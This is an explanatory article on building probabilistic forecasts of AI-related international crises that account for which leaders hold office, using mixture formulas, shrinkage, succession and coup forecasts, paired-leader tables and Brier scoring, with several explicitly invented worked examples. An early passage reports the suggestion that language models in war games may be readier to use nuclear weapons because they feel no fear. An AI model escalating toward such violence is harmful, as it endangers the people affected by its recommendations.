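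Running a game many times does not solve these problems. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. If a simulated president attacked in 300 of 1,000 runs, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, but it would apply only to how often this model attacks under these instructions. The real president's probability of attacking could be 5% or 60%.

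A real leader also has information that the model lacks. A model relying on public information could have misjudged Putin in 2022, just as French analysts did. A model also has nothing to lose. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev, and that language models may be readier to use nuclear weapons because they don't feel fear.

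## How to put leader-specific risk into a forecast

War games cannot supply a probability for a real leader, but a forecaster can build one from a few numbers that are easier to judge one at a time:

1. Start from a structural base rate, *b*, for crises between comparable countries, adjusted for conditions that outlast a leader, such as relative power.
2. List the people who may hold the office during the period, and give each a probability, *w*. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a real list usually needs an entry for "someone else".
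3. Estimate *e*, the chance of a crisis if that person is in office.
4. Shrink each estimate towards the base rate, because the evidence on any one leader is thin. The shrunk estimate is *r* = *b* + *k*(*e* − *b*), where *k* runs from 0 for worthless evidence to 1 for perfect evidence.
5. Multiply each leader's *r* by that leader's *w*, and add up the results.

For *n* possible leaders, the forecast is

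P(crisis) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*r*<sub>n</sub>

Statisticians call this a mixture because it averages the forecasts for several possible futures, weighting each forecast by how likely that future is. In the invented example below, the base rate is 2% a year and *k* is 0.3.

| Leader | Chance of holding office (*w*) | First estimate (*e*) | Shrunk estimate (*r*) | Contribution (*w* × *r*) |
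|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 1.7% | 1.02% |
| B | 30% | 2% | 2.0% | 0.60% |
| C | 10% | 12% | 5.0% | 0.50% |
| Total | 100% | | | 2.12% |

The forecast is about 2.1%. C has a 10% chance of holding office but accounts for nearly a quarter of the risk. If C won, the forecast would rise to 5%, of which 3.3 percentage points would be leader-specific risk compared with A.

The base rate is probably the weakest number in the table. There have been hardly any international crises over AI, so a forecaster has to estimate it from similar events, such as attacks on nuclear programmes. If the right base rate is 4% instead of 2%, that error affects the total more than anything in the later steps.

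### Who will hold office

Betting markets offer a starting point for elected leaders. On 20 October 2026, Polymarket traders gave JD Vance a 43.8% chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination, down from about 53% in early September, and Marco Rubio a 15.1% chance (Stevenson 2026, *JD Vance and Marco Rubio Are Both Losing Ground in 2028 Race*). In August, *AOC and Ossoff Overtake Newsom in 2028 Democratic Presidential Nominee Prediction Markets* (Evans 2026) described a three-way race for the Democratic nomination. If each party has an even chance of winning the presidency, Vance's chance of being elected president is about 22%. A forecast for 2030 therefore needs to include at least six possible presidents, or a few groups of similar candidates.

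Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Prediction markets had a great election night* that the same markets had correctly favoured the Democrats to win both chambers of Congress in November. That result is weak evidence that they can predict a nomination two years away. Traders were also betting on which senior official would leave the Trump administration first, and Pete Hegseth was the favourite. Those odds are useful too, because an American president's advisers are among the few people who can restrain a decision to use force.

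An autocrat's departure is harder to forecast because it has no fixed date. Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* says "We don't know" who will follow Xi, and adds that nobody knows when or how he will go. As of December 2024, the 213 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Will Xi Jinping continue leading China in 2030?* together put the chance that he will at 62.8%. If the risk is spread evenly over five years, that implies about a 9% chance each year that he leaves. The risk is probably higher around the party congress due in 2027.

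Coups and revolts have their own research literature. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) studied 45 cases between 2001 and 2014 in which a leader gained or lost power outside the country's rules. About 35% were classic military coups and another 38% were mass protests.

Most countries are at almost no risk of this in a given month, so the method uses two equations. One estimates whether a country is vulnerable at all, based on slow-moving conditions such as wealth and repression. The other estimates when a vulnerable government might fall, based on triggers such as protests. The researchers built seven such models and averaged them, giving more weight to those that had predicted well and differed from the rest. Unrest in neighbouring countries was central to the model that got 68% of the weight. The model based on the leader's own characteristics, such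 as length of time in power, got less than 1%.

Beger and his colleagues tested the average on nearly two years of data that they had not used to build it. Given one month in which a leader fell irregularly and one in which nobody did, it assigned the higher risk to the first 84% of the time. But the data contained only eight months with an irregular fall. At the threshold they chose for raising an alarm, the average caught about a quarter of the falls, and about half of its alarms came within six months of one.

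Beger and colleagues forecast a 28% chance of an irregular leadership change in Ukraine between April and September 2014, compared with 6% in Thailand and 3% in Russia. Thailand's army seized power that May. To turn monthly risks into a risk for the whole period, they multiplied together the chances of getting through each month without such a change and subtracted the result from 1. A constant risk of 0.5% a month comes to 3% over six months and 38% over eight years.

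Newer estimates are patchy. CoupCast, a project that forecasts coups with machine learning, has public figures up to August 2021, and its team planned to relaunch it in 2025. *Breaking point* (2025), from Denmark's export credit agency EIFO, ranks the most vulnerable governments. None of this covers natural death, which matters for Xi and Putin. In ordinary life tables, a man of 73 has about a 3% chance of dying within a year, though a head of state presumably gets better medical care.

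Definitions can distort these numbers. Octagon AI's *Which leaders will leave office in 2026?* summarises the rules of one market that does not count death as leaving office, so the killing of Ali Khamenei in February would not have counted. Deadlines also matter. Around the end of April 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be a leadership change* (2025) gave a 30% chance that at least one of America's "foreign adversaries" would change leader that year. American forces captured Nicolás Maduro three days into 2026, and Khamenei died eight weeks later, so a slightly later deadline would probably have changed the answer.

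Khamenei's death also shows that a crisis can remove a leader, so exits and crises are not independent. The prospect of an exit can also affect a crisis. *After Xi*, by McGregor and Blanchette, opens with a remark by the scholar Myron Rush that a coming succession crisis influences how a dictator rules.

### How far to shrink

The right value of *k* depends on how much leaders really differ and how well anyone can tell:

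*k* = (variance of the true differences) / (variance of the true differences + variance of the errors)

In the earlier example of the noise defence, the true differences were typically 1 percentage point and the analyst's errors were typically 3, so *k* = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If the base rate is 2% and the analyst puts a leader's risk at 12%, the forecaster should say 3%. The typical error is then about 0.95 points, compared with 1 for ignoring the leader and 3 for accepting the analyst's estimate. Shrinkage gains very little here, but it keeps the analyst's estimate from making the forecast worse on average.

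Easterly and Pennings adapted their version from research on schoolteachers, where a class's test scores are a noisy guide to how good its teacher is. In their formula, *k* rises with a leader's time in office because luck averages out. Four years of growth data would justify a *k* of about 0.26, and sixteen years about 0.59, using the values in their simulations and ignoring differences between countries. In practice they had to shrink a leader's apparent effect by a factor of about six. A few years without a war contain much less information than a few years of growth figures, so they should get even less weight.

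### One leader for eight years

In another invented example, 90% of possible leaders carry a 1% risk of a crisis each year, and the other 10% carry an 11% risk. The average annual risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. Nobody can tell beforehand which kind of leader will take office, and whoever does will stay for eight years.

A forecaster who ignores leaders would apply 2% to every year. The chance of at least one crisis in eight years is then 1 − 0.98<sup>8</sup>, or 14.9%. Allowing for the two kinds of leader gives

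0.9 × (1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup>) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.89<sup>8</sup>) = 13.0%

| What the forecaster assumes or knows | Chance of at least one crisis in eight years |
|---|---|
| Every year carries 2% | 14.9% |
| One leader stays, kind unknown | 13.0% |
| One leader stays, known to be the risky kind | 61% |
| One leader stays, known to be the other kind | 8% |

Accounting for a dangerous leader separately slightly lowers the forecast's total chance of at least one crisis. The 2% average already includes that leader, so the expected number of crises stays at 0.16. But when one person is responsible for much of the risk, crises tend to occur together in the same future, and a second crisis under the same leader adds nothing to the chance of at least one.

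Modelling leaders therefore mainly changes how the risk is distributed across election outcomes. A forecaster who would otherwise have given 15% whoever took office now gives 61% for one outcome and 8% for the others. This is very useful to anyone who can prepare after the election, but it makes little difference to someone who needs a single number today.

The total does rise if the forecaster had been picturing a typical leader instead of averaging over all possible leaders. The typical leader here has a 1% risk each year, or about 8% over eight years, which leaves out about two-fifths of the total risk. The total also rises if today's possible leaders are more dangerous than the past leaders used to calculate the base rate.

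The forecast should change as evidence arrives. A risky leader has a 63% chance of avoiding a crisis for four years, and other leaders have a 96% chance. After four years without one, the probability that the leader is risky falls from 10% to about 6.8%, and the yearly risk of a crisis falls from 2% to about 1.7%. Even this small drop may be too large for an autocrat, since Valenzuela Correa and Smith found that autocrats get into more disputes the longer they rule.

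Evidence about character works the same way. Suppose 60% of risky leaders describe a foreign conflict as inevitable before they take office, and 20% of the others do. A leader who talks like this has a 25% chance of being the risky kind, which puts the yearly risk at 3.5%. That is well above 2%, but far below the 11% a forecaster would give after deciding that this leader must be dangerous.

### Two leaders at once

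The risk of a crisis between the United States and China depends on both leaders, and the effect of one may depend on the other. If it does, the forecaster needs the probability that each pair of leaders will be in office together and the risk of a crisis under that pair. The yearly risks below are another invented example.

| | Cautious leader in Beijing | Bold leader in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious leader in Washington | 1% | 2% |
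| Bold leader in Washington | 2% | 20% |

Replacing one cautious leader with a bold one raises the risk by one percentage point. Someone who tested each country separately would therefore expect the risk with two bold leaders to be about 3%, but it is 20%.

If each country has a 20% chance of a bold leader and the two are independent, the total risk is 0.64 × 1% + 0.32 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% = 2.1%. But they may not be independent, because a frightening breakthrough or a hardliner abroad could help hardliners at home. If each country's chance is still 20% but the chance that both have a bold leader is 10% instead of 4%, the total rises to 0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 2% + 0.10 × 20% = 3.1%. So with two leaders, a forecast that ignores who they are can be too low.

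The interaction could also go in the opposite direction. DiLorenzo and Rooney found fewer disputes between leaders with similar backgrounds, and a bold leader might be most tempted to attack when the other leader seems weak. There is even less evidence on any particular pair than on one leader, so estimates for pairs need more shrinkage.

### Holding events fixed and varying the leader

Scenario planners usually keep the same leader and vary the events. For example, Brookings sets out three pathways for US-China relations under Trump. To learn about leader-specific risk, a planner has to run the same events with different leaders.

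To compare leaders, a planner could adapt one of RAND's exercises, such as the crisis that Predd and colleagues ran six times. People briefed to decide as different presidents would all receive the same events and the same set of recommendations. The presidents should be people who might plausibly hold office, and each briefing should rely on what that person had said and done before any such crisis.

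It would help to run the comparison twice. The first run gives every president the same advisers, to isolate the president's own effect. The second gives each president the advisers he or she would probably appoint, which is closer to what would happen after an election. Each player should also play more than one president, in varying order, so that the planner does not attribute a player's boldness to the president.

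Six runs would be far too few to estimate probabilities. A planner would need about 80 runs per leader to distinguish reliably between one who attacks in 20% of runs and one who attacks in 40%. A handful of runs could still show where the leaders' choices diverge and what reasons they give. If all the leaders choose the same option, that is some evidence that the risk is structural.

Analysts often make such comparisons only in words. Continuum Economics' *Succession and Strongmen Leaders* judges that new leaders in China after Xi's death would likely pull back from potentially aggressive decisions on Taiwan. Without a number, nobody can put this claim into a forecast or check it later. An estimate such as "3% a year under Xi and 2% under a successor" would be specific enough for others to dispute.

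### Where these forecasts go wrong

A common mistake is to blame a leader's character for what circumstances caused. In an earlier example, hawks had disputes in 6% of their years and doves in 2.8%, but the whole difference arose because countries chose hawks in dangerous times. The formula for total risk should still use those two figures, since a hawk's arrival is a sign of danger, but the leader-specific risk is zero. Before estimating anything, a forecaster should decide whether to estimate the total risk or only the part the leader causes.

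Partisan dislike is harder to notice in yourself. A forecaster can check for it by writing down the evidence about a candidate, removing the name and party, and asking what the same record would imply about a politician they admire. They can also ask people from both parties to estimate the risk. If Democrats put it at 9% under the Republican candidate and 1% under their own, and Republicans say the reverse, the gap probably reflects their politics more than the candidates.

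Forecasters can count the same leader effect twice. A base rate for personalist regimes already includes the effect of unchecked leaders, so a forecaster who starts from it should not raise the risk again for that reason. A market price for an American strike likewise already reflects what traders think of the president. Traits can also overlap, so a forecaster who adds the full risk for a military career to the full risk for having led a coup counts some of it twice.

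Because the formula produces decimals, it is easy to report a forecast more precisely than the inputs justify. In the table of leaders A, B and C, *k* was 0.3, but nobody could rule out 0.1 or 0.5. Across that range, the total varies only from 2.0% to 2.2%, but the estimate for C varies from 3% to 7%. A forecast of "about 2%, and perhaps 3% to 7% if C wins" reflects this uncertainty.

Past results are unlikely to show who is right about such numbers. The usual grade is the Brier score, the average of the squared gaps used earlier for the Iran forecasts, so lower is better. Suppose a leader's true yearly risk is 6%, and one forecaster says 6% while another says 3%, roughly the risks that Williams estimated for the most hawkish and most dovish leaders. Their expected scores are

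- saying 6%: 0.06 × 0.94² + 0.94 × 0.06² = 0.0564
- saying 3%: 0.06 × 0.97² + 0.94 × 0.03² = 0.0573

If the true risk of a crisis is 6% a year, a forecaster who says 6% can expect a Brier score only 0.0009 better than one who says 3%. Luck can easily hide a difference that small. There is a 61% chance that eight years will pass without a crisis, in which case the forecaster who said 3% will have the better score. It would take about 1,000 independent yearly forecasts for the expected gain to be twice its standard error.

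### How platforms and panels word their questions

Most questions on forecasting platforms that name leaders are about whether they will meet or stay in office. Good Judgment Open's *Will Donald Trump and Xi Jinping next meet in person* (2025) opened in July 2025 and resolved as yes that October. *Trump-Xi Meeting Prediction Market Odds At 2%* (Francis, 2026) reports that before the Washington summit in September 2026, Polymarket traders gave an endorsement on Taiwan about a 2% chance.

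Forecasting questions about policy, and especially about AI, usually name countries as the actors. In May and June 2025, Good Judgment Open (2025) ran a question about an agreement on tariffs or export controls that "both the US and China" would have to acknowledge. In October 2024, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* was a 20% chance by 2030 and 37% by 2040. In March 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which works with the American government, framed AI competition as a matter of "which countries will take the lead". In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), professional forecasters assessed ways for the United States and China to reduce nuclear risks from AI.

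Naming countries rather than leaders makes sense in a forecast about a treaty by 2040, because nobody knows who will be in power then. It makes less sense for a decision due in a few weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump signed an order on vetting AI models less than two weeks after postponing a similar one. Anyone asked in May whether "the US government" would adopt such a policy by the end of the month was in effect being asked whether Trump would change his mind.

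Expert surveys also tend to leave out changes of leader. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI and world order in 2035. The questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, listed seven events that might change their expectations, including an AI accident, a conflict between the United States and China, and the nationalisation of an AI laboratory. A change of leader in Washington or Beijing was not on the list, though respondents could add other events in a text box. CFR also asked them to rank four sources of escalation, such as autonomous weapons and misread signals, none of which concerned who was in charge.

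That omission limits what a forecaster can learn from the answers. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that more than 70% of the experts thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change, and that they saw an agreement between Washington and Beijing as the most likely route to binding rules. In a separate account of the results, CFR reports that 53% expected a conflict between the two countries to concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. How an accident led to an agreement or a conflict would depend partly on the two leaders, but a forecaster can't tell from the survey whether the experts had particular leaders in mind.

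The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI specialists and skilled forecasters, has focused on technology and its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers AI research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later round on AI's overall impact on society and when AGI might arrive.

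Conditional questions could fill the gap. They ask for the chance of one event if another happens and if it does not. Metaculus asked about an AI treaty between the United States and China, conditional on an American ban or forced sale of TikTok. The 11 forecasters gave the treaty a 1% chance with the ban or sale and 5% without. The ban or sale happened, but the treaty did not. Metaculus then annulled the 5% forecast, so its accuracy can't be checked. Another Metaculus pair asked how the arrival of AI that can develop AI software would depend on whether the "US restricts compute before 2026". Both conditions are government actions, but the same format would work for who wins an election.

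Forecasters can estimate beforehand whether such a question would be worth asking. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled forecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views on AI risk, and measured how informative each would be. In the eight-year example, learning which kind of leader had taken office would improve the expected Brier score by 0.025, about 28 times the gain from forecasting 6% instead of 3%. The question is valuable there because the risk differs so much between leaders, and it would hardly be worth asking if the risks were 1% and 2%.

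A platform that asked forecasters for the chance of an AI crisis under each leading candidate could check before the election whether their answers were consistent, although it could never score the answers for the losers. Suppose forecasters give one candidate a 40% chance of winning and a 6% risk of a crisis if elected, and the other a 60% chance of winning and a 2% risk. Their overall forecast of a crisis should then be 3.6%. If they say 7% when asked for the overall risk directly, at least one of their numbers is wrong.
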